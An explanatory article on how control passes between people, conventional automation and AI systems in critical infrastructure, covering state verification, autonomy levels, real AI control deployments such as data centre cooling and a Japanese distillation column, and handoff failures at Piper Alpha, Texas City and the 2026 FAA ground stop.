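# Handoffs of control between people and AI systems in critical infrastructure, and how the state of the system is verified

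## What changes hands in a handoff of control?

A handoff of control, which safety guidance often calls a handover, is the transfer of control over a running system from one person, team or machine to another. Handoffs occur at every shift change in a refinery or an air traffic centre, when a maintenance crew temporarily takes charge of a piece of equipment, and when a person takes over from automatic control or gives control back to it. Critical infrastructure (the power, water, transport and communication systems on which a society depends) seldom stops during a handoff, so the new controller must run a process that is already under way without having watched how it reached its current state. For decades, handoffs took place between people and fairly simple automatic devices, but AI systems now also give and receive control.

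In an invented pumping station, one pump pushes drinking water uphill to a storage tank through two parallel pipes, A and B, each with its own motor-driven valve. An AI system sets the pump speed to keep the tank between 60 and 90 per cent full and to do most of the pumping when electricity is cheap. An operator some kilometres away supervises this station and a dozen others, and can override the AI system at any time. Today a contractor is repairing valve B, so the valve is shut and all the water goes through pipe A. The operator has capped the pump at 70 per cent of full speed because anything faster would put too much pressure on that pipe.

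Equipment of this sort is operational technology (OT), which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The operator sits in a control room, which the US government's pipeline rule *Control Room Management / Human Factors*, published in the Federal Register, defines as an operations centre whose staff monitor and control a facility remotely. A setpoint is the target value that a controller tries to hold, such as a pump speed or tank level. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes an AI agent as software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. Most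 current agents run on a language model and act through software tools. The AI system at the station could be much narrower, such as a model that outputs one number every few minutes. An agent in its place might also read the maintenance log, change the speed cap and message the contractor, so there would be more to hand over.

Control in such a plant is layered. In a basic control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and works out a command, and an actuator (a motor, valve or breaker) carries out the command. NIST explains that loops can be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint of another. At the station, the AI system picks a speed, and a conventional controller inside the motor drive adjusts the motor many times a second to hold it. An operator who takes over from the AI system normally takes over only the outer loop, choosing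 the speed while the drive continues to hold it. If the operator also switches the drive to manual, they immediately have far more work to do. Knowing that an operator took over is therefore of little use without knowing which loop they took over.

### Authority, responsibility and knowledge

A handoff should transfer control authority, responsibility and knowledge of the system's state together. Control authority is the technical and organisational right to issue commands that the equipment will execute. Responsibility is the duty to keep the system safe and to answer for what happens to it. Knowledge of the system's state is what the new controller needs to use the authority well.

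Suppose a day operator hands over to a night operator. Authority passes when the night operator logs on, and responsibility passes when the night operator signs the log. Knowledge of valve B's condition passes only if the day operator mentions it. Otherwise, the night operator sees a falling tank level and a speed cap with no evident reason, removes the cap, and overloads pipe A with a permitted command.

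US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require pipeline companies to define a controller's authority and responsibility in normal operation and the controller's role in abnormal conditions and emergencies. Companies must also define a method of recording shift changes and any handoff of responsibility. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024), a paper on the joint design of people and machines, calls for consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility. Including capability is useful because authority is of little use to someone who lacks the skill or time to exercise it.

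When one party to a handoff is an AI system, responsibility stays with humans. CISA and its partners hold that humans remain responsible for functional safety, the protection of people and property from physical harm. If the AI system has set a pump's speed since midnight, the operator has been responsible for the pump all night without issuing the commands or having much of the knowledge behind them. The operator can take back command in a second but may need many minutes to acquire that knowledge, and is still responsible for the pump in the meantime.

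Here, a controller is whoever or whatever is issuing commands at a given moment. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) similarly allows for a human or another external agent. US pipeline rules reserve the word for a qualified individual, but that person need not touch the equipment. PHMSA (2018), the US pipeline regulator, counts a control-room worker as a controller if they watch the remote monitoring system and direct a field technician to move a valve.

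An operator, a contractor, a conventional automatic controller or an AI agent can give or receive control in a handoff, and a handoff can cover only part of a plant. When the operator released valve B this morning, the contractor took control of that one component. The AI system kept control of the pump, and the operator kept the right to override the AI system, so the small station now has three controllers. The contractor knows the most about valve B but has no control over the pump.

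### Four kinds of state

System state means the facts that determine, at a given moment, what a system will do next. Sorting these facts into four kinds is useful for a handoff because the kinds go out of date at different rates and leave different traces.

Physical condition includes the level in the tank, the pressure in pipe A, the position of each valve and the temperature of the pump's bearings. It changes even when nobody acts, so a reading from half an hour ago may be useless. Configuration is how people or software have set the plant to run, including the speed cap, the alarm limits, whether the pump is in automatic or manual, and which of two level sensors the software uses. A setting stays the same until someone changes it, so people stop noticing it. Work in progress covers anything started but not finished, including the repair of valve B and the permit that records what the contractor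 may do and until when. Sensors often don't detect this work.

The fourth kind is the internal state of the outgoing controller. A day operator may suspect that a level sensor reads high and intend to refill the tank before the morning peak. Even a conventional control loop may keep a running total of past errors that affects its next command. An AI system's internal state consists of its activations (the numbers passing through its neural network), its working context, its stored memory and its plans. People can currently read only part of this. The controller's internal state is part of the state of the system because it affects what happens next. If the AI system has queued a higher pump speed for ten o'clock, when electricity gets cheaper, and nobody clears the queue, the command may arrive after the operator has taken over.

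No single source holds all four kinds. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*, point out that system records are precise and timestamped but cover only what instruments measure, while people's accounts capture intentions and strategy but are prone to omissions and memory lapses. In their experiment, participants got partway through a set of tasks under time pressure and interruptions, then wrote a report for a successor. Across 13 cases, the researchers estimated that the report and system records together preserved more useful information about the state than either did alone. The reports also contained much strategic advice that the scoring did not credit. The sample was small, and the researchers scored the text of the reports without having a successor resume the work. The result is therefore evidence about what a handoff can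 convey, but not about how much a recipient would absorb.

### Commanded, indicated and actual state

A controller with a full set of readings can still be wrong about a single valve, because the valve's commanded, indicated, and actual states can differ. The commanded state is what a person or automated system told the valve to do, the indicated state is what the display shows, and the actual state is the valve's physical position.

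Late in the afternoon, the contractor has refitted valve B's motor and restored its power but has not yet tightened the coupling that joins the motor to the valve stem. The operator believes the job is done and sends the command to open. The motor turns, switches inside its housing register a full turn, and the screen shows valve B open, but the valve has not moved. Because the screen matches the command, the operator lifts the speed cap and sends the pump's full flow through pipe A.

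Other faults produce other combinations:

| Commanded | Indicated | Actual | How it can come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open | Everything works |
| Open | Open | Shut | The coupling is loose, or the screen merely repeats the command |
| Open | Shut | Open | The valve moved but its position switch stuck |
| Open | Shut | Shut | The motor had no power, and the display is right |
| Shut | Shut | Open | The contractor opened the valve by hand with the position switch disconnected |

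When the command and the display disagree, the operator at least has a reason to telephone the contractor. The dangerous rows are those where the command and the display agree but the valve is in a different position. The operator cannot detect this error from the valve's display, but could detect it with a flow meter in pipe B, because the meter's reading does not pass through the motor or its switches. State verification means checking the actual state against evidence that depends on neither the command nor the previous controller's report.

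The same split can affect settings. An operator may have set the cap at 70 per cent, and the screen may still show 70 after a restart has returned the motor drive to its factory value of 100. The split can also affect work in progress, such as when someone signs off a permit before the last bolt is in.

### How a handoff begins

Handoffs differ most in how much time the parties have and in whether the outgoing controller can still answer questions.

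A planned handoff, such as a shift change or the release of a valve for maintenance, is the most comfortable kind on both counts. *Shift handover*, guidance from the UK safety regulator HSE, divides it into preparation by the people leaving, an exchange between the two sides, and cross-checking by the people arriving as they assume responsibility. The same guidance applies to mid-shift handoffs between operations and maintenance staff.

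In a requested handoff, the current controller asks someone else to step in. The AI system at the station might find that the readings from its two level sensors differ by 15 percentage points, hold the pump at its present speed and call the operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists typical occasions for a request, such as when the agent cannot get past a failure, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for power grids that keeps the operator in touch with events by alerting them in advance when the AI system's confidence in an action is low. The software can request a handoff only if it detects that something is wrong, so it would not call the operator if both level sensors had the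 same error and their readings matched.

An operator can also force a handoff, for example by overriding the AI system after seeing the pressure climb in pipe A. The AI system is still running and may be halfway through a sequence of commands, so the operator needs to know which commands have already taken effect. Feng and colleagues leave some design questions open, including how an agent should respond when a user demands control.

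Failure can also cause a handoff. If the server that runs the AI system crashes at night, the contents of its working memory are lost, and nobody can query it about why the pump was running at 55 per cent. Control passes to the fallback, which runs the system when the current controller fails or withdraws. At the station, this could be a simple device that starts the pump when the tank falls to 60 per cent and stops it at 90, with an alarm to wake the operator. CISA and its partners want every process that depends on AI to have a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual operation. One failure may cause two handoffs, first from the AI system to the simple device and then from the device to a person.

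### From advice to unsupervised control

How much there is to hand over depends on how much the AI system was doing. Researchers have long graded this on scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Current scales do not fully match. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compiles them, includes one scale where "consultant" is a role of the AI and another where it is a role of the user. Four levels are enough to describe the AI's role at a pumping station.

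At the lowest degree, the AI system advises. It proposes a speed, and the operator decides whether to enter it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this AI-assisted full human control and give the example of GridOptions, a tool that offers grid operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. If the AI system fails, the operator loses some help but has held control authority throughout.

In the next type of system, the AI prepares each command that needs approval, and the pump does not respond until the operator accepts it. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, call this having a human in the loop and recommend it for decisions where an error could do major harm. The operator keeps formal authority, but after accepting two hundred sensible proposals may read the next one quickly. Feng and colleagues count such rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of this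 arrangement. How often the operator is involved also depends on which actions need approval. A rule that covers every change of speed keeps the operator busy with the pump all day, whereas one that covers only speeds above the cap may not involve the operator for weeks.

Under supervision, the AI system acts first while a person watches and can interrupt it, override it or take back control. Engineers call this having a human on the loop, and the pumping station described above is an example. Taking over is a substantial change for the operator, who may not have set a pump speed for days. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems can grow before operators notice them.

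At the far end, the AI system acts alone. Sharma and Pursiainen see a role for this where people are physically too slow, as in balancing electrical load within milliseconds, provided that predefined safety limits and fallbacks are in place. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, users of the most autonomous agents have only an activity log and an emergency off-switch. An off-switch is adequate for their example of an agent writing a research report, but at the station it would leave no controller in place while the town kept drawing water from the tank.

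Feng and colleagues treat the degree of autonomy as a design decision separate from the AI's capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let a less capable one run unattended on a narrow task. Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure to need several degrees of autonomy at once, or to switch between them, depending on the function. The AI system at the station might set pump speeds below the cap under supervision, ask for approval above it, and only advise on the valves. If a manager then removes the approval step, control authority over the higher speeds passes from the operator to the AI system. This is a handoff even though it happens without a shift change, and the operator may learn of it only when the pump speed next changes.

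## Where does AI already help run infrastructure?

A few AI systems already send commands to working equipment without a person approving each one. The best-documented examples cool buildings and data centres or control part of a chemical plant. In the control rooms of large networks, AI mostly gives advice. Much of the public information about these systems comes from the companies that built or use them. Those companies can describe their supervision and fallback arrangements precisely, but they have a commercial interest in reporting success.

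### Data centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and entered it themselves. They found this laborious, and by 2018 the company was letting the system send its commands directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), software in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predicted how much energy different combinations of actions would use. The software chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety constraints, and sent it to the data centre. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling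 "all by itself", though operators still supervised it.

A command had to pass two checks before it reached the equipment. The AI software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and compared the rest with limits that the operators had set. The data centre's control system then compared each command with a separate set of limits. At the pumping station, the equivalent would be a motor drive that rejected any AI command for a speed above 70 per cent. A command within the limits can still be wrong for the plant's actual state, for example because a temperature sensor reads too low.

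An operator could end AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then took over. If the AI system breached a safety constraint, the plant switched automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state, and the transfer was smoothed to prevent sudden changes. Google also restricted the AI system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return. Efficiency improved by about 30 per cent, compared with the 40 per cent cut in cooling energy that Google had reported for the advisory system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40 per cent figure because it was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

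DeepMind and Google next tried the approach outside their own data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, on a university campus and in a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. The AI system chose settings for a plant that chills water for air conditioning, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. A rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the AI system's recommendations had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the AI system breached a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a command. Trane or the DeepMind and Google team could also switch off AI control by hand, after which Trane had to flip the switch again to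 resume it.

To compare energy use fairly, the researchers alternated daily between the AI system and the rules for three months at each site. A switch transferred control of the chiller plant in a moment, but the new controller then had to deal with conditions the old one had created, so they left the first two hours after every switch out of the comparison.

Some handoffs resulted from errors in the written operating limits rather than danger in the plant. Facility managers had never needed to write down every limit they followed. With the researchers, they listed 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings, and some of these conflicted. The conflicts sometimes left the AI system with no permitted action, so it gave up control. Engineers also discovered some data faults only after noticing that the AI system was no longer controlling the plant.

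Luo and colleagues also describe a setting that could easily mislead an operator taking over from the AI system. The chilled water had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) on the main supply sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main one, so the AI system learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to 45°F. The operator would see a setpoint above the limit and no note explaining it. Lowering it to 45°F would only waste energy, but if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor and left the setpoint at 47°F, the water would come out too warm.

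The AI system cut energy use by 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the two trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Researchers have since reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a working data centre. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

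Jim Gao, co-author of the 2018 account, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells this kind of control, according to the company's *Built on operational expertise*. In March 2026, Phaidra announced that its AI agent was sending setpoints to liquid-cooling units in live data centres, including some of the cloud company CoreWeave's (Phaidra, 2026). By Phaidra's own figures, the agent responds to the servers' power draw in under ten seconds, while a conventional controller waits three to five minutes for the coolant to warm up. Phaidra suggests that sites can run warmer cooling water once the agent keeps temperatures steady. If these figures are right, a site that did so would have less margin should the agent fail and a conventional controller take over with its delay of several minutes.

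### A distillation column in Japan

At an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, an AI system has controlled part of the process for more than four years. The plant distils butadiene for synthetic rubber. Previously, an operator had to adjust two valves for one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Staff say they had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional controls, in *"A world's first" is now routine*, published by Yokogawa, which supplied the AI system.

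Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored, describes a gradual transfer of control. Engineers first trained an AI system on a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. Operators then spent six months reviewing its proposals and typing the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. After that, the AI system operated the valves directly. Its first continuous run, in early 2022, lasted 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption after a trial of almost a year.

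The AI system may move the two valves within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that automatically block unsafe operation) remain active, and operators can stop the AI system. During the 35-day run, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop the system, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Staff at Yokkaichi describe the fallback as returning to normal operation of the plant's control system. Conventional automation had never been able to control these valves properly, so a person would presumably have to adjust them every 15 minutes again. The cooling plants could return to their earlier software, but Yokkaichi needs an operator who can still adjust the valves by hand, perhaps after years of little practice. ENEOS reports no model-related problems in that time, but neither account of the plant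 is independent of the companies involved.

### Control rooms for electricity, rail and air traffic

A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines of a power grid. If a line is about to carry more power than it safely can (congestion), control-room staff can change how lines are connected or how much power stations produce. TenneT, the Dutch operator, uses an advisory tool called GridOptions for this work. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it in one passage as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, and in another as one of the first.

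GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against each of its plans, so they have to weigh the plans rather than simply accept or reject one answer. According to *GridOptions Tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions*, the tool's plans for switching lines significantly improve on the strategies that operators already knew. If the tool fails, operators can return to their usual method. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as looking for a solution from experience and testing it in a simulator.

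That fallback takes time. Mussi and colleagues calculate the latest time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect at 15:00 and the remedy takes 20 minutes. The operator must choose by 14:40, so if GridOptions fails at 14:30, they have ten minutes to find a plan by hand.

AI tools in transmission control rooms remain in assistance mode, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, but Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid (2026), reports that it turned a decision-support tool called the Optimizer into a "fully automated autopilot" between January and May 2025. The Optimizer chooses and activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance, without waiting for a person. A plausible fallback would be for the Optimizer to advise and a person to act, as before, but this would not help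 if the Optimizer itself had failed.

Many 2026 announcements concern future work. Air Space Intelligence (2026) advertised a collaboration with the utility National Grid as "operational AI", but the first tasks are choosing where to connect new equipment, planning for extreme weather and mapping outages. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports US government funding for tools that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. A US national laboratory plans to test such tools in its own control centre (AZoM, *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*). PJM, a large US grid operator, held its first summit on applying AI only in October (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

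Railway control-centre staff reschedule trains after a disruption using software that automates the work to varying degrees. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention a Swiss system that monitors traffic and suggests alternative routes, and an automatic dispatching assistant at German Railway. Mussi and colleagues write that operators are also exploring systems that would reschedule trains by themselves while supervisors review performance and adjust priorities.

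In air traffic management, supervisors alone decide when to split a sector (a block of airspace) or merge it with another. A proposed AI system would recommend these changes or make them automatically. Splitting a sector passes some of its aircraft to other controllers, so the system would decide when controllers hand over aircraft to one another. AI4REALNET (2026), a European project on AI assistants for such networks, maintains that humans remain accountable.

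### Remote operation at Yggdrasil

A plant with nobody on site isn't necessarily controlled by AI. Aker BP is building the Yggdrasil oil and gas development more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast and plans to start production in 2027. Staff in Stavanger will operate its three platforms, two of which will normally have no one aboard. Gerhard Koch, an executive at the supplier Siemens Energy, writes in POWER Magazine that the companies are designing the field so that they can add AI later. They plan to use it to spot anomalies, list priorities for operators and plan shifts around equipment condition and maintenance. Their long-term goal is to start up at the press of one button.

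For now, Yggdrasil is an example of planned remote control by people. Distance will still affect every handoff there. An operator at an onshore plant who doubts a valve's indicated position can send someone to look, but the operator of an empty platform must rely on instruments or wait for a helicopter.

### How common is autonomous control?

The best figures come from data centres, though they measure operators' willingness to use AI rather than their actual use of it. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked owners and operators which operational decisions they would let an adequately trained AI system make. Of 613 respondents, 71 per cent would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Only 31 per cent would let it adjust settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent a year earlier.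 Sixteen per cent would let it automatically change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, up from 14 per cent. They add that few organisations have experience with AI built for data centres, and that those that do are slow to share results for fear of losing a competitive advantage.

In November 2026, the Finnish outlet ETN reported that Timo Lindfors of Advania knew of no site in Finland where AI changed an OT network, the data network that connects industrial equipment, without human approval. Advania is an IT supplier that had surveyed the market for these networks. His statement reflects one supplier's knowledge and covers only the networks, so it does not rule out an AI system that adjusts a valve or a pump. Lindfors argues that an AI system should present a plan for undoing any change before making it, and he expects companies to begin with tasks whose consequences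 they can contain.

Nobody has a reliable count of AI use across whole sectors. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes "limited visibility" of where organisations use AI and how dependent on it they have become. RAND's project with the UK's AI Security Institute is using interviews, surveys and workshops, mainly on energy and water, to develop a way to monitor exposure to AI, the weaknesses it creates and the measures in place to manage them. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI has cited "growing dependency" as a risk.

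### Routine and rare handoffs

In these deployments, AI most often gives advice that a person accepts or ignores, as with GridOptions, and the person keeps control. Planned switches between an AI system and a conventional controller are also well established. They happened daily in the Trane trials and are comparatively easy because the conventional controller can run the plant alone and the AI system changes only a limited set of values.

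Sudden takeovers by a person who must then do the work by hand appear to be much rarer. Yokkaichi is the clearest case of a plant that depends on such a takeover, but its published record describes long periods in which nobody needed to take over. The 35 days without a takeover there are good evidence that the AI system could control the column, but they provide no evidence of how well an operator would have coped if it had stopped on day 20. None of these accounts describes a handoff from one AI system to another, or from a general-purpose AI agent that can read logs, message staff and reconfigure a plant. Agents with broad permissions do already work in cloud services, where some have caused incidents.

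## How have unverified states caused accidents?

The three accidents described here happened on an oil platform in 1988, at a refinery in 2005 and in the US air traffic network in November 2026. AI caused none of them. Each time, somebody resumed work on equipment that was not in the state they believed it was in. Official investigators spent years on the two older accidents, but findings on the third are still preliminary.

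### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was a North Sea platform that produced oil and gas for Occidental. Cooling the gas produced condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane, and a pump forced it into the pipeline that carried the oil ashore. There were two of these pumps, A and B, one of them a standby. Each had a relief valve that opened to release liquid if the pressure rose too high. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018), pump A's relief valve was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, where nobody working at the pump could easily see it.

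On 6 July 1988, operators on the Piper Alpha oil platform shut down pump A for work on its drive coupling, and maintenance staff used the shutdown to have the pump's relief valve tested. Each job had its own work permit. According to witness evidence to the public inquiry, summarised in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990), workers removed the valve in the early afternoon and it passed its test, but they ran out of time to refit it that day. They almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate, which nobody tested for leaks.

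The maintenance staff knew the valve was missing, but the operators did not. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the inquiry's report, the maintenance supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how far the job had got. At the shift change, the day and night crews discussed the pump but not the valve. Neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve, and the two permits did not refer to each other.

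The night crew knew that pump A was out of service for maintenance but that work on the pump itself had not begun. As far as they knew, the pump was complete and only disconnected. Macleod and Richardson explain that staff kept suspended permits in the safety office and filed them by trade, so an operator looking there for everything that affected pump A could have missed the valve permit.

At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. According to Sylvester-Evans, a production supervisor collected the permit for pump A and signed it off so that the crew could return the pump to service. The maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. Both signatures concerned the pump and did not confirm the state of the valve upstairs. The crew then apparently started pump A, and condensate escaped around the metal plate, which nobody had fully tightened. The vapour ignited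 at about 22:00. As little as 30 kilograms may have leaked, over about 30 seconds.

Part of this sequence is a reconstruction, because most of the physical evidence lay on the seabed and nobody who saw the explosion at close range survived. The inquiry examined at length whether the night crew knew about the valve. It also considered other causes, such as liquid entering a gas compressor or ice-like deposits blocking the pipework of pump B. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the missing valve was the most likely cause.

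### Texas City, 2005

The record of the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is much fuller, because the plant's control system stored its readings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) combines those data with tests on the instruments and 370 interviews. On 23 March 2005, after a month of maintenance, a crew was restarting a 52-metre distillation tower that separated a liquid called raffinate into a light and a heavy product.

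The tower's level transmitter measured only a short span near the bottom. It read 100 per cent when the liquid reached 2.7 metres and could not show a higher level. One alarm used the transmitter's reading and sounded at 72 per cent. A second alarm had its own switch, set at about 78 per cent, to guard against a fault in the transmitter.

Operators had already reported that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair until after the start-up because they thought there was too little time. The sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid, had been too dirty to use for several years. On 22 March, instrument technicians began testing the alarms, but a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up. The supervisor then initialled the start-up form to confirm that the tests were complete, so anyone who relied on the form would have believed that the alarms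 worked.

The night lead operator began filling the tower after 2 a.m. from a small control room beside the unit, while a colleague in the central control room ran two other units. The written procedure called for a level of 50 per cent. Operators usually went higher because the level tended to drop later in a start-up, and a loss of flow from the tower could damage the furnace. When filling stopped, the transmitter read 99 per cent and the true level was about 4 metres. The first alarm had sounded at 3:09 a.m., but the second failed to sound, and the fault went unreported because nobody noticed it.

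The lead operator hadn't ticked off the steps on the start-up procedure. He left about an hour before his shift ended, after speaking briefly with his supervisor and the colleague in the central control room. The log entry for the night's work was "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ("Raff" was raffinate, and to "pack" equipment was to fill it.) The Board's report also gives a shorter wording of this entry. Neither version includes how full the tower was, what other equipment held liquid or which step came next.

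Shortly after 6 a.m., the day operator took over in the central control room from a colleague who had not done the filling and could report little beyond what was in the log. The operator understood the log entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the night shift had also filled the heat exchangers and connecting pipes. The day supervisor who knew the unit best arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

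At a morning meeting, managers concluded that the start-up could not go ahead because the storage tanks appeared to be full, but nobody told the crew, and the supervisor told them to proceed. The day operator understood that he must not send the heavy product to storage, so he shut the valve that let it out of the tower. His colleagues outside thought the restriction applied to the light product. From 9:51 a.m., liquid flowed into the tower and almost none flowed out, although a faulty flow reading showed some outflow.

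The gap between the indicated level and the actual level then grew for three hours:

| Time | Indicated level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% (about 2.7 m) | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The reading fell while the tower filled because the transmitter was miscalibrated and deep under the liquid. Its output depended on the liquid's density, which decreased as the furnace heated the liquid. The day operator found the falling reading believable because, in earlier start-ups, he had seen the level drop as the tower warmed up and liquid moved into the surrounding equipment. The second alarm was silent, which seemed to confirm that the level was coming down. The misleading log entry may also have contributed, since an operator who knew that the pipes and heat exchangers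 were already full would have had less reason to expect the tower to drain into them.

Operators could have found the error with simple arithmetic. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, or roughly 2,500 barrels in three hours, about two-thirds of its capacity. Subtracting the false outflow reading of 4,100 barrels a day still leaves enough to fill more than half the tower. But the control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens, and the procedure did not explain how to compare them.

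At 12:41 the pressure rose, and the crew put this down to overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier start-ups. The day operator was also worried that no heavy product was leaving, and began to open the exit valve. This was sensible but too late, and it made the contents expand faster, because the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming liquid through a heat exchanger. At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top into a pipe leading to three relief valves. The valves opened and sent it to a drum with an open chimney, from which it erupted. The vapour exploded at 13:20, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

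### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

A ground stop is an order that keeps aircraft from taking off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, relies on a communications network that the contractor L3Harris owns and operates. L3Harris has been replacing the network's old copper lines with optical fibre. The work includes installing new routers, which direct data between parts of a network.

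On 1 December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the failure to Congress, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The attempt failed and the work stopped. The technician returned on 13 November and again had considerable difficulty. Bedford said the technician did not know that the primary fibre line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of messages spread from the backup copper line into the wider network.

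The trouble reached air traffic control at about 15:30 Eastern time. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older equipment unstable. Radio and radar data became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports, and at several facilities that handle arrivals and departures. The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026) reports that the FAA stopped departures nationwide because it could not identify the cause.

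About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers brought them down safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. Hours into the disruption, an FAA employee helped trace the source to El Dorado, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where equipment had changed about three weeks before. Technicians also disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Flights resumed at 20:15.

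The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines. Military & Aerospace Electronics also gives a lower figure of 9,132 from the flight tracker FlightAware. The total passed 18,000 over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The FAA cautions that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation.

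The parties agree that the work at El Dorado was involved, but disagree about what went wrong there. According to Bedford, the causes were an improper configuration and a bad installation on a faulty line. KSL reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, told senators a day later that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data". He considers the router itself sound, according to MeriTalk. L3Harris attributes the flood to an "incompatibility" between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, according to WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026).

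Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, made the new routers, and Cisco made the ones that became overloaded. According to the Hindustan Times article, Cisco's analysis found that L3Harris had used Juniper routers that had a certain broadcasting feature switched on, and had put them in the wrong parts of the network. Cisco considers the feature better suited to the centre of a network than to an outlying site such as El Dorado. It also faults L3Harris for being slow to detect the instability. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says its product performed as the contractor had configured it.

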